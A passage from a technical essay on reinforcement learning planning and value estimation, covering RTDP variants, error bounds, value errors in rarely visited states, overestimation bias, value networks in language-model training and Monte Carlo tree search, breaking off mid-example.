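McMahan and colleagues measured the same effect on four test problems. In A and B, the planner controls a car's acceleration on a racetrack, while C and D take place on a grid. In A and C, actions go wrong fairly often but in limited ways. In B and D, a random action replaces the chosen one with probability 0.01. The table gives expected costs from the start state before any trials. The last column is for a policy that acts on pessimistic values, which they compute by a separate method.

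| Problem | Optimistic estimate | True best cost | Cost of acting on optimistic values | Cost of acting on pessimistic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| B | 19.0 | 19.9 | 13 billion | 20.1 |
| C | 52 | 176 | 15,283 | 485 |
| D | 63.0 | 116.7 | 7,662 | 117.1 |

On problem B, the optimistic estimate of the start state's value is within 5% of the truth, yet a car that follows the optimistic values almost never finishes, so an accurate value at the start state is no evidence that the policy is good. The pessimistic values gave much better policies on three of the problems and a slightly worse one on problem A.

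### What the convergence result covers

The guarantee for RTDP has four conditions. The number of states is finite, some policy reaches a goal with probability 1 from every state, every action outside the goal has a positive cost, and the starting values are optimistic. If trials from the start state then continue forever, the values of all relevant states converge to the optimal values, and the agent ends up acting optimally in them. A relevant state is one that some optimal policy can reach from the start. (The driver's trip has positive rewards, which would break the third condition, but it always ends within two steps, so the agent can't wander forever.)

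The guarantee does not cover the values of other states, which can stay too optimistic forever. The planner can reject a route once it looks worse than the best one. Suppose the driver also has a third road, with a true value of −1,000 and an optimistic starting estimate of 9. The short road is worth 9.98, so the trials settle on it and the third road's estimate stays at 9. This error does no harm as long as every trip starts from the usual place and goes as the model predicts. But if a diversion puts the driver partway along the third road, the planner will be using values it never checked in any trial.

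The jam, by contrast, is a relevant state, because the best plan is to take the short road and wait in any jam. RTDP will therefore eventually get its value right, but this may take a long time because simulated trials miss the jam as often as real trips do. The chance that none of the first 1,000 trials enters the jam is 36.8%, and it takes about 4,600 trials to bring that chance below 1%.

With a complete model, the delay does little harm in the original example. A planner that reaches the jam for the first time looks one step ahead, compares −10 for waiting with −5,000 for not waiting, and waits. The delay matters more if waiting is impossible and every jam ends in the accident, because the short road is then worth only 4.99 and the long road is better. If the jam's starting value is 0, the planner will keep recommending the short road until a trial enters the jam, so after 1,000 trials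 there is still a 36.8% chance that it recommends the wrong road.

### Labeled RTDP: checking every reachable state

The original RTDP has no stopping test. Bonet and Geffner added one, and their later Labeled RTDP (2003) uses the same idea. After a trial, the program checks the visited states in reverse order. For each one, it lists every state the greedy policy could reach from there and computes the Bellman error at each. If all the errors are below a tolerance $\epsilon$, it labels all the listed states as solved. Otherwise, it backs up the states whose errors are too large. Later trials end as soon as they reach a solved state, and planning ends when the start state is solved.

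Helmert and Röger give a small example with a tolerance of 0.005. At the first check, another backup would change one state's value by 0.02, so the program performs the backup. At the next check, another backup would change the value by only 0.002, so the program labels the state as solved.

This check does not depend on how probable a state is, so it can catch the jam. After the first trial on the short road, the jam is on the list because the model gives it a probability above zero. The check finds an error of 10, or 5,000 if there is no room to wait, and corrects it with a backup. Ordinary trials might miss the jam 1,000 times before backing it up.

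Bonet and Geffner prove that the procedure always finishes and that, for any tolerance $\epsilon$ below some $\epsilon_0$, it gives an optimal policy and values within $\epsilon$ of the true values on all relevant states. They compared it with value iteration on three racetracks. On the second track, RTDP with the stopping rule was about ten times faster and used about a hundredth of the updates. On the third, value iteration could not solve the full problem on their computer. Most of the gain came from ignoring states that the car can never reach. When they restricted value iteration to reachable states, it solved the third track in 207 seconds with 3.8 million updates, but RTDP was still faster.

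Labeled RTDP's check takes a lot of computation when every policy has some chance, however small, of visiting very many states. McMahan and colleagues call this dense noise. It is common in robotics, where a standard model of movement errors gives every position a positive probability. Labeled RTDP then has to check nearly every state, including those with a probability of one in a trillion.

### Why a small Bellman error is not an error bound

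Labeled RTDP and most similar methods stop when the Bellman error is small on every state that the policy can reach. With discounting, this limits the value error to at most $M/(1-\gamma)$, a bound given by Wingate and Seppi. Problems with a goal usually have no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ and the formula gives no limit.

The difficulty is that small errors add up over a run. Hansen and Abdoulahi (2015), in *Efficient Bounds in Heuristic Search Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, start from a known result for optimistic values. Let $J(s)$ be the estimated cost after the latest round of backups, $c$ the largest change in that round, and $N(s)$ the expected number of steps to the goal under the current policy $\mu$. Then the policy's true cost satisfies

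$$J_\mu(s) \le J(s) + (N(s) - 1)\,c$$

If $c = 0.01$ and the goal is 20 steps away, the policy costs at most 0.19 more than the estimate. If the goal is a million steps away, the extra cost can be about 10,000 with the same Bellman error. If the policy never reaches the goal, $N(s)$ is infinite. Finding $N(s)$ takes as much computation as evaluating the policy exactly, so most programs skip it.

In McMahan and colleagues' example with two actions, the first backup changes the value from 10 to 11. A program with a tolerance of 1.5 would stop there, with an estimate of about a tenth of the true cost and a policy that stays put forever. Real tolerances are much smaller, but how small they need to be isn't known in advance. Bonet and Geffner prove only that a suitable $\epsilon_0$ exists. When McMahan and colleagues needed a fair tolerance for the older methods, they divided the accuracy they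 wanted by the expected number of steps under an optimal policy, which isn't known until the problem is solved.

Hansen and Abdoulahi found a cheap way out for problems in which every action has a positive cost. Let $g$ be the smallest of those costs. A policy that never reaches the goal has to pay at least $g$ at every step, so some value must keep rising by at least $g$ in each round of backups. If the largest change is smaller than $g$, the policy must therefore reach the goal. Its cost is then at most

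$$\frac{(J(s) - c)\,g}{g - c}$$

Suppose the value in the two-action example has just risen from 95 to 95.5, so $c = 0.5$. With $g = 1$, the cost of the lower-cost action, the bound is 190. Hansen and Abdoulahi suggest that $g$ could instead be the smallest cost among the actions that the current policy uses. That policy uses only the higher-cost action, so $g = 10$ and the bound is $95 \times 10 / 9.5 = 100$, which equals the true cost.

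They tested the bound on four standard problems in which every action has a cost of 1. They used LAO*, a search method that updates every state the current policy can reach. The last two columns give the round at which the program could first prove that its policy reaches the goal, and the round at which it could first prove that the policy was within a millionth of the best.

| Problem | States | States an optimal policy visits | Goal proved | Near-optimality proved |
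|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 21,371 | 2,262 | 42 | 64 |
| Car on a hill | 250,000 | 82,910 | 49 | 263 |
| Double pendulum | 160,000 | 146,153 | 16 | 54 |
| Elevator | 14,976 | 18 | 217 | 400 |

The bound sometimes got worse during planning. Hansen and Abdoulahi trace the jumps in the bound on the racetrack problem to moments when the greedy policy started visiting different states, where the Bellman error was larger. The earlier, smaller errors were correct only for the states that the earlier policy visited.

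This bound is tightest when all actions have equal costs, but in a problem with rare disasters the costs differ widely. If the lowest-cost action takes a few seconds and the highest-cost one causes an accident, $g$ is tiny compared with the total cost and the bound becomes very loose.

### Bounded RTDP: following the uncertainty

McMahan and colleagues' method, Bounded RTDP, keeps an upper and a lower bound on each state's optimal value instead of a single value. Planning can stop when the two bounds at the start state are close together, because the optimal value there must lie between them.

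The bounds also limit how far the policy can be from optimal, if the pessimistic bound meets a further condition. In terms of cost, the pessimistic value of every state must be at least as large as the value a backup would give it. McMahan and colleagues show that a policy that acts greedily on such values never costs more, from any state, than that state's pessimistic value. Their two-action example shows that no similar result holds for optimistic values. If the bounds at the start state differ by 0.1, the policy that acts greedily on the pessimistic values therefore costs at most 0.1 more from there than the best possible policy. This error bound requires neither discounting nor an estimate of the number of steps.

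The program also uses the bounds to decide where its trials go. Actions come from the optimistic values, as in RTDP, but the next state is no longer a fair draw from the model. If $U$ and $L$ are the upper and lower bounds, the program chooses successor $y$ with probability

$$\frac{P(y \mid s,a)\,[U(y) - L(y)]}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid s,a)\,[U(y') - L(y')]}$$

so it favours states that are both fairly likely and poorly known. A trial ends when the sum in the denominator, which is the expected gap one step ahead, becomes small compared with the gap at the start. The program then backs up the visited states again in reverse order, so that what it has learned at the end of the trial reaches the start at once.

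Suppose an ordinary trip on the short road is worth between 9.5 and 10.5, a gap of 1, and the jam is worth between −5,000 and 0, a gap of 5,000. The weights are $0.999 \times 1 = 0.999$ for the ordinary outcome and $0.001 \times 5{,}000 = 5$ for the jam. The program chooses the jam with probability $5/5.999$, or about 83%, instead of once in 1,000 trials. The chance of missing it three trials in a row is less than 0.5%.

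Before the visit to the jam, the short road could be worth anything from 4.49 to 10.49, so it could be better or worse than the long road, which is worth 8. One backup in the jam, where the driver can wait, sets both bounds there to −10. The short road is then worth between 9.48 and 10.48, so it is the better choice. The gap between the jam's bounds is now zero, so no later trial goes there.

McMahan and colleagues compared Bounded RTDP with Labeled RTDP and with HDP, a related method that searches systematically instead of by random trials. Planning stopped when the gap at the start state was at most 0.1. On the two problems with dense noise, Bounded RTDP was significantly faster than both other methods. On problem D, it was 6.4 times as fast as HDP when both started from informative values, and 3.2 times as fast when both started from crude ones. On problem B, Labeled RTDP and HDP visited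 all 21,559 states, while Bounded RTDP visited 28% of them and brought the gap down to 0.1 in only 10%. The speed ratios depend on the problem, since adding more unlikely states would slow the other methods further.

Hansen and Abdoulahi point out, however, that keeping two bounds doubles the computation, and that a valid pessimistic bound is harder to find than an optimistic one. McMahan and colleagues' method for computing a pessimistic bound has to visit every state at least once. Their alternative is a fallback action with a known worst case, such as stopping and waiting for help. In the jam, waiting is such an action.

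The guarantee applies only to the expected cost from the start, so it can leave large gaps between the bounds in rare states that contribute little to that expectation. If the probability of a jam is 0.001, a gap of 100 in the jam adds only 0.1 to the gap at the start, and planning can stop without reducing it. The bounds, like the values from prioritised sweeping, are also valid only for the model used to compute them.

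### Stopping once the decision is settled

Bounded RTDP may keep narrowing the gap between its value bounds after the gap has stopped affecting any choice. Suppose the jam involves a long series of further decisions, and the planner's bounds on its value are −110 and −10. The short road is then worth between 9.88 and 9.98, which is better than the long road even at the lower bound. With a stopping gap of 0.01, Bounded RTDP would still send trials into the jam.

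Sanner, Goetschalckx and colleagues try to avoid this waste in *Bayesian Real-time Dynamic Programming*. Their variant, VPI-RTDP (VPI stands for "value of perfect information"), treats every value between a state's bounds as equally likely and estimates how much the current decision would improve, on average, if the planner learned the state's true value. For the tangled jam the estimated improvement is zero, so the trial normally ends. Because this calculation considers only the current decision, the program still continues the trial with a small probability (0.001 in the experiments). It also goes back to Bounded RTDP's rule when the gap between a state's bounds is still close to its maximum, because the estimate is not very informative there.

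On the largest racetrack that Sanner and colleagues tested, VPI-RTDP performed similarly to Bounded RTDP with about a third of the time and a third of the states. Its advantage grew with track length. They chose these tracks partly because a large share of the states don't matter to the best policy, which favours VPI-RTDP.

This saving can leave value estimates in rare states unreliable. The choice of road is settled, but the best action inside the jam may still be unknown, and VPI-RTDP is even less likely than Bounded RTDP to make the updates needed to learn it.

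### Priorities and trials compared

Prioritised sweeping and Bounded RTDP both multiply a transition probability by a change in value. Prioritised sweeping uses a change that has already happened to choose which predecessor to update, while Bounded RTDP uses a change that could still happen to choose which successor to visit. Bounded RTDP can therefore send a trial into the jam before any value there has changed, which prioritised sweeping can't do.

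Prioritised sweeping can carry a large change to every part of the model, including states the agent can't reach from its start, but it doesn't update any state whose value already agrees with its successors' values. RTDP doesn't update states that its trials don't reach, however large the error there. It would never correct the third road's value of 9, whereas prioritised sweeping would correct it as soon as a backup included the −1,000.

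Still, it often makes sense to concentrate on likely states. In the elevator problem, an optimal policy visits only 18 of 14,976 states, and accurate values for most of the others would change nothing. An error in an unlikely state can affect the expected result from the start only in proportion to the probability of reaching that state.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2006), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Bounds for RTDP and Rand-RTDP*, give a theoretical version of this argument. They note that RTDP's values can take a long time to converge because some states are hard to reach, but that it behaved at least as well as Labeled RTDP in Bonet and Geffner's 2003 experiments. They therefore count mistakes instead of measuring value error. A mistake is a step at which the value of the agent's policy from the current state is more than a chosen $\epsilon$ worse than optimal. For a version of RTDP that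 skips very small updates, they prove that, with high probability, the total number of mistakes over an endless run is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\epsilon$ and a few other quantities.

That is reassuring about ordinary performance, but the count weights all mistakes larger than $\epsilon$ equally, so one wrong choice in the jam can count the same as one slightly slow turn. The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the driver's rewards, which run from −5,000 to 10, are rescaled to that range, the difference between a short road worth 4.99 and a long road worth 8 shrinks to about 0.0006. Counting the wrong choice between them as a mistake requires an $\epsilon$ smaller than that, which makes the bound on the number of mistakes enormous.

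Strehl and colleagues' second algorithm, Rand-RTDP, can miss rare outcomes because it saves time by averaging over a random sample of next states instead of all of them. An ordinary RTDP backup at the start always includes the jam, with weight 0.001, but a backup based on 100 samples would leave it out 90% of the time. To deal with this, their theory requires a sample size that grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, which for the two roads means millions of samples per backup.

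Skipping updates to improbable states stops being safe when the probabilities change. Suppose the tangled jam's value is known only to lie between −110 and −10, and roadworks raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.05. The short road's value now lies between 4 and 9, a range too wide to show whether it beats the long road, although the earlier plan was provably within 0.1 of the best. A planner can recover if it has time to run new trials under the new probabilities, or if it searches afresh from its current state, as Monte Carlo tree search does, but not if it must act immediately on its stored values.

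Bounded RTDP also needs valid upper and lower bounds on state values, which come from a known model and a table with a separate entry for each state. A neural network gives a single estimate with no guaranteed bounds, so researchers often use the disagreement among an ensemble of networks as a rough substitute for the gap between the bounds.

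## How a learned value function becomes wrong where data are thin

Training a neural network on some states can also change its value estimates for unvisited states, because the states share weights, whereas in a table those estimates would stay the same. The network's estimates for unvisited states are often good, and networks could not play large games well otherwise, but they are not tested against any training example.

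### The visit-weighted objective

Training a network requires a single measure of error to reduce. The usual one is the mean squared value error,

$$\overline{\mathrm{VE}}(w) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\bigl[v_\pi(s) - \hat{v}(s,w)\bigr]^2$$

where $\hat{v}(s,w)$ is the network's estimate with weights $w$, and $\mu(s)$ is the visitation distribution during training. The true value $v_\pi(s)$ is unknown, so in practice a sampled return or a backup takes its place. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, this weighting makes errors in frequently visited states count for more than errors in rarely visited ones. Nobody has to compute $\mu$, because each visit supplies one training example.

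Suppose a game program's values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the largest possible error is 2 and its square is 4. If a group of states accounts for one training visit in a million and every value in the group is as wrong as possible, the group adds $0.000001 \times 4 = 0.000004$ to the average squared error that training minimizes. Lowering the average squared error on the other states from 0.01 to 0.009996 would reduce the overall average by about as much as correcting the whole group.

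If an opponent steers the game so that half of all visits fall in that group, the same errors contribute $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ to the average squared error. A program that valued every position at 0 would have an average squared error of at most 1, so the trained network could now be less accurate than that program.

The weighting makes sense for ordinary performance. Barker and Ras (2017), in *Unsupervised Basis Function Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, even group states into cells that share a value and use more cells in the regions the agent visits often. For a fixed policy, they prove that the error on the usual measures can be made arbitrarily small under certain conditions, mainly that the agent spends most of its time in a small part of the state space. In their experiments, the method regularly doubled or tripled the reward earned with a fixed grouping. But the guarantee is little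 assurance about a state like the jam in the two-road example, which would probably share a cell with other rarely visited states.

### Coverage

The 0.000004 and the 2 come from the same network with the same errors. What changed is the group's share of visits, from one in a million to one in two, and the ratio of those shares is 500,000. The coverage ratio for a whole problem is the largest such ratio over all states and actions:

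$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of the training data and $d$ is the share of visits in use. The average squared error in use is at most $C$ times the average in training. The game example reaches this limit, because $500{,}000 \times 0.000004 = 2$.

The ratio also appears in the standard bound on value error. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the value error at a state and action is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average size of the Bellman error over the states and actions that the policy goes on to visit. Training only measures the Bellman error on its own data, and converting from one distribution to the other brings in $C$:

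$$|\Delta(s,a)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\bigl[|\epsilon|\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[|\epsilon|\bigr]$$

In this version, $d$ counts the policy's visits from $(s,a)$ onwards and discounts the later ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) uses a corresponding result for the estimated value of a whole policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average Bellman error of 0.001 in training, the bound on the value error is 0.1 if $C = 1$ and 5 if $C = 50$. If the policy visits a state-action pair missing from the data, $C$ is infinite and there is no bound.

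Both cases occur in the two-road example with a driver who always takes the short road and waits in jams. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 0.001 to 0.05, the coverage ratio for waiting in a jam is about 48. The ratio for pushing on is infinite because the driver has never tried it. Data on a state therefore don't help estimate the value of an action that was never taken there.

When $C$ is large, the values can be wrong even if training error is low. Whether they are wrong depends on how the network generalizes to states with little data.

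### Generalising from unlike states

The learner's estimate of +5 for pushing on in a jam could come from its training in ordinary traffic. If overtaking a slow lorry has usually earned about 5, and the network represents a lorry and a jam similarly, it will assign a similar value to pushing on in the jam. The network has no examples that distinguish the two cases, and more training on lorries won't provide any.

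A larger network doesn't necessarily help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) show this with a problem in which each state is a single number and has ten possible actions. They gave the learner the exact true values at a set of sampled states, leaving out two neighbouring states for each action. A degree-6 polynomial was not flexible enough to fit all the samples. A degree-9 polynomial fitted them but was less accurate at the states in between.

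States and actions that appear in the data only a few times have the same problem in a milder form, because networks trained by gradient descent typically struggle to fit under-represented parts of their data (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021, *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*).

### Choosing the maximum of noisy estimates

The largest of several value estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten estimates is then about 1.54 on average. Q-learning uses that maximum in its backups, so it overestimates the state's value by about 1.54 on average.

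Thin data make this bias worse. If each estimate is an average over 100 visits instead of one, the errors are a tenth as large and the bias falls to about 0.15. If nine of the actions have 100 visits each and the tenth has only one, the tenth has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, although it is no better than the others. Taking the maximum therefore selects the actions with the least data disproportionately often.

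van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if $m$ actions have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero with a mean square of $B$, then the largest estimate is at least $\sqrt{B/(m-1)}$ too high. With ten actions and $B = 1$, the bound is 1/3. The result doesn't require the errors to be independent or random.

How much the bias matters depends on how far apart the actions' true values are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose true values differ by 0.231. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 produce a bias of 0.003, but errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 produce a bias of 0.18, nearly four-fifths of that difference.

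Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing an action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_2\bigl(s',\, \arg\max_{a} Q_1(s',a)\bigr)$$

In the original version, the learner assigns each experience at random to one of the two value functions, so their errors are largely separate. In the example with ten actions, $Q_1$ picks an action it happens to overestimate, but $Q_2$'s error for that action is zero on average, so the bias disappears. Double DQN gets a similar effect with less overhead by using the older copy of the network that DQN already keeps for its targets as the second set of estimates.

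On Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the values that networks predicted during training with the returns that the trained agents received. DQN's predictions consistently ended up too high, in some games by a very large factor, and its scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the actual returns, and its scores were more stable. The conditions were fairly favourable to DQN, because the games were deterministic and the network was flexible.

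Double Q-learning can't remove an error that both value functions share. If neither has data on pushing on in the jam and both generalise from lorries, both will value it at about +5, so the second estimate won't correct the first. Van Hasselt and colleagues also distinguish overestimation from deliberate optimism about untried actions, because overestimation appears after updates, in values that look settled.

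### Bootstrapping from unsupported values

Backups copy a wrong value for an unvisited state into states that have plenty of data, which makes the error more damaging. Rawat computes a small example in which an engine has low or high mileage and its owner can keep it or replace it. The policy keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one, and the discount factor is 0.9. The data include every combination of mileage and action except replacing at high mileage. Rawat sets the estimate for that missing combination ten units too high and solves the Bellman equations for the other three.

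| Mileage and action | In the data | True value | Estimate | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | 8.18 |
| Low, replace | yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | 7.36 |
| High, keep | yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | 9.00 |
| High, replace | no | 4.31 | 14.31 | 10.00 |

The Bellman error is zero on all three observed combinations, but the value error is between 7.36 and 9.00. Keeping an engine at high mileage leads to a state where the policy replaces it, so the error of 10 in that next state is discounted to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The figures imply that keeping an engine at low mileage leads to high mileage half the time, so the error for that combination is $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 8.18) = 8.18$.

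The decisions in this example are still correct because the overvalued action really is the best one at high mileage. If the missing estimate is ten units too low instead, the decisions become wrong, even though the Bellman error on the observed data is still zero. By the same arithmetic, replacing at high mileage then looks worth −5.69 and keeping looks worth −4.92, so an owner who acts on these values never replaces the engine. According to Rawat's figures, that policy is worth 2.00 at high mileage, compared with 4.31 for the best policy.

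Rawat also tested this with neural networks, in an economic model where the agent decides how much capital to carry into the next period. The training data were 2,000 steps taken by the best policy, which covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible combinations of state and action because it kept returning to the same few situations. One method minimised the Bellman error directly and reached an average of 0.00014. The other held its targets fixed for a while between updates and ended at 0.209, about 1,500 times higher. Their average value errors over all combinations were almost the same, at 7.38 and 7.31. With either method, the action with the highest estimated value was the right one in only about 6% to 8% of states.

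### Why new experience corrects some errors and leaves others

RTDP's trials correct optimistic errors but not pessimistic ones, and much the same happens when a network learns from its own experience. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a feedback loop in which exploitation corrects values that are too high, but only exploration corrects values that are too low.

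Exploration corrects some underestimates much sooner than others. If a driver undervalues the short road and so keeps to the long one, occasional random choices will correct this fairly soon, because the driver chooses a road on every trip. Correcting the value of an undervalued action inside the jam takes much longer. If the driver always takes the short road and makes one decision in twenty at random, the driver will randomly try that action about once in 40,000 trips.

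The estimates that stay wrong on rarely visited states are therefore probably too low more often than too high, as long as the agent keeps learning and the environment stays the same. Overestimates remain where the agent hasn't yet had a chance to act on them.

Learning only from a fixed dataset, known as offline reinforcement learning, removes even the first correction. It appeals in fields such as medicine and robotics, where trying things out is expensive or dangerous. As Gulcehre and colleagues explain, the maximum in the backup ranges over all actions, including those that the data lack, and some of the network's estimates for those will be far too high, which is called extrapolation error. Backups copy the high estimates into other states. Because the network gives similar inputs similar values, raising the values there can raise the original estimate again, and the estimates can grow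 without limit.

One remedy is to avoid taking the maximum over action values during training. The network learns the values of the policy that collected the data, and the agent picks the highest-valued action only once it is deployed. Another term in the training objective pushes the values of unrecorded actions below those of recorded actions that led to success. Its developers report that overestimation fell by orders of magnitude. Other offline methods make their estimates deliberately pessimistic where data are scarce.

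Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of identical Double DQN networks on Atari games to test how much acting matters when the data stay the same. In each pair, the active network chose the actions, while the passive network received the same training batches in the same order but never acted during training. The active networks learned to play, but the passive ones generally did much worse.

The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active network usually took, but different values to the others. After 100 million steps, they gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

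In a further test, the passive network used the active network's values as its targets. The overestimation disappeared, but most of the difference in performance remained. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is wrong generalisation from a narrow set of data, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem. In another test, a trained network stopped learning and only supplied data, while an exact copy of it kept training on that data. The copy's performance still fell quickly in all but the easiest games. More random actions in the data helped substantially, while a larger memory of past experience mostly delayed the decline.

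### Value error measured against visit frequency

Networks often value unfamiliar states well. In one of Rawat's simulations, an operator controls a battery at a wind farm, and the state consists of continuous quantities such as wind, price and charge, so the agent practically never meets the same state twice. DQN earned 1,108 dollars a day with three such variables and 1,107 with four, compared with 1,110 and 1,113 for dynamic programming on a coarse grid. Values probably change smoothly with wind and price here, so the network can estimate a new state's value from nearby states it has visited. These are average earnings, though, so a large error in an extremely rare state would not show up in them.

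Board games allow a more direct test, because a solver can compute the true value of a position. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of many sizes with AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns games by playing against itself and combines a value network with a search over future moves. They ranked positions by how often they occurred. The frequency of the $n$th most common position was proportional to $1/n^\alpha$ (Zipf's law), with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0. When $\alpha$ is 1, the 10,000th most common position occurs a ten-thousandth as often as the most common one.

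In Connect Four, the error in the network's value estimates, measured against a solver, tended to rise gradually as positions became rarer, with no sharp cutoff. Difficulty can't explain the rise, because the rarer positions were easier to solve. They tend to come late in the game, when few continuations are left, and the solver's computing time fell exponentially with rarity. Larger networks were more accurate overall, and the largest came close to perfect play with the help of search.

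In Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from each other, the value error of all but the largest networks jumped by up to a factor of ten at a certain rank, where the share of late-game positions rose from almost zero to more than 80%. The largest networks fitted the late-game positions better but became less accurate on openings, and they played worse as a result. Neumann and Gros explain that late-game errors do little harm because so few moves remain that even an unguided search could find the best one. Reducing error on rare states therefore doesn't improve play if it makes the network less accurate where decisions are harder.

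The Oware measurements have two limitations. They compare values with the results of training games, not with a solver's results. They also leave out positions that occurred only once, which were most of the positions encountered, so the size of the error is unknown where data are thinnest.

Sampling rare states more often during training may help. Neumann and Gros mention an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on positions from human chess games. The networks solved more chess puzzles when training sampled every distinct position equally than when it sampled positions in proportion to how often people had played them.

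### Value networks in language-model training

Language models are a recent test case with very thin data. When developers train a model to solve mathematical problems, the state is the problem plus the text the model has written so far. Two long solutions are rarely identical, so most states occur only once. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach a correct final answer from it.

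Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method, uses a value network to estimate which parts of a solution raised the probability of success. The network learns from final results, so every point in a solution has the same target, either 0 or 1. If a partial solution has an even chance of success, its target is still 0 or 1, and the network can learn that its value is 0.5 only by generalising across similar texts.

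Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested a value network's predictions in *VinePPO*. For each reasoning step, they had the model write 256 continuations and took the share of correct answers as the true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that share. For a seven-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the value network's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. The network often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a correct answer, and low values to promising ones.

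The network was even worse at comparing steps. For most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet its explained variance, a standard measure of how well a value network predicts results, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates good training. One likely reason is that much of the variation in results comes from the difficulty of the problems, so a network that recognises easy problems can predict results well even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one.

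The errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the network to rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. This fits the board game results but is weaker evidence, because they sorted errors by position in the solution, not by how often similar text occurred in training.

Two years later, *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much the same weakness in newer models. It tested only whether a value network could predict if the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in a solution. The network's accuracy was 50.34% at the first check and 45.91% at the last, so training did not make it better than guessing. In one example, the chance of success fell by 0.992 after the model incorrectly wrote that an equation had a single solution, but the value network predicted a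 rise of 0.036.

Wang and colleagues then built a value network that adds up a series of changes instead of evaluating each partial solution from scratch. In a controlled comparison, it predicted the direction correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard network with the same training objective. With the new network, PPO scored 7.0 points higher on mathematical tests with one model and 8.4 points higher with another. These gains are large for a difference of two percentage points in accuracy, and it is unclear how much of them comes from better predictions of direction. Other recent attempts include HL-Gauss PPO, which trains the value network as a classifier, and VAPO, which changes the training procedure to reduce bias in long solutions.

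Many developers avoid the problem by using methods such as GRPO, which has no value network and compares whole solutions to the same problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead estimated a value at each step, as PPO does, but replaced the value network with simulation. At each step, the model writes nine continuations, and the share that reach a correct answer is the estimated value. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. They became more accurate towards the end of a solution, where the network became less accurate. Each round of training took longer, but the method reached PPO's best accuracy in up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less time. It requires restarting from any chosen state, which is easy with a partial text or in a simulator but usually impossible on a real road.

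## Whether tree search corrects wrong values: evidence from games

A strong game program seldom acts directly on its network's value for the current position. It searches ahead first, and the values of later positions can expose a mistake in the first one. For example, a network may overrate a move that loses the queen, but it will value the position accurately once the queen is gone. Search corrects mistakes less reliably in positions that were rare in training, because the network's values for the later positions may also be wrong.

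Board games are a good place to measure whether tree search corrects wrong values. Their rules are exact, so the search can simulate each move without error, and solvers can provide the right answer for some positions.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and the programs modelled on it use Monte Carlo tree search. Their network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being the best one, and the value estimates the result of the game, from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit or a simulation:

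1. Start from the current position and choose a move with the formula below. Keep choosing moves until the path reaches a position that is not in the tree.
2. Add that position to the tree and take its value from the network. If the game is over there, use the actual result.
3. Include this value in the running average of every position on the path.

At each position on the way down, the search chooses the move $a$ with the highest score:

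$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. On the opponent's turns, the search therefore looks for moves that are bad for the program. $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to that move, $N$ is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for likely moves with few visits. When the search has used all its visits, the program usually plays the most visited move.

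*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tree search in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, treats unvisited moves. Such a move has no average value yet, so KataGo gives it an initial value somewhat below the average for the position it is played from.

The policy makes the search very selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

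Every value in the tree comes from the network, except the values of finished games. Search can therefore correct a wrong value only if it reaches the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

### How a wrong value survives the averaging

Suppose a program is considering a move that loses to one particular reply. The network misses this and gives 0.99 to the positions after every other reply. Of the first 100 visits, 95 return 0.99 and 5 find the refutation, which is worth −1. The average is

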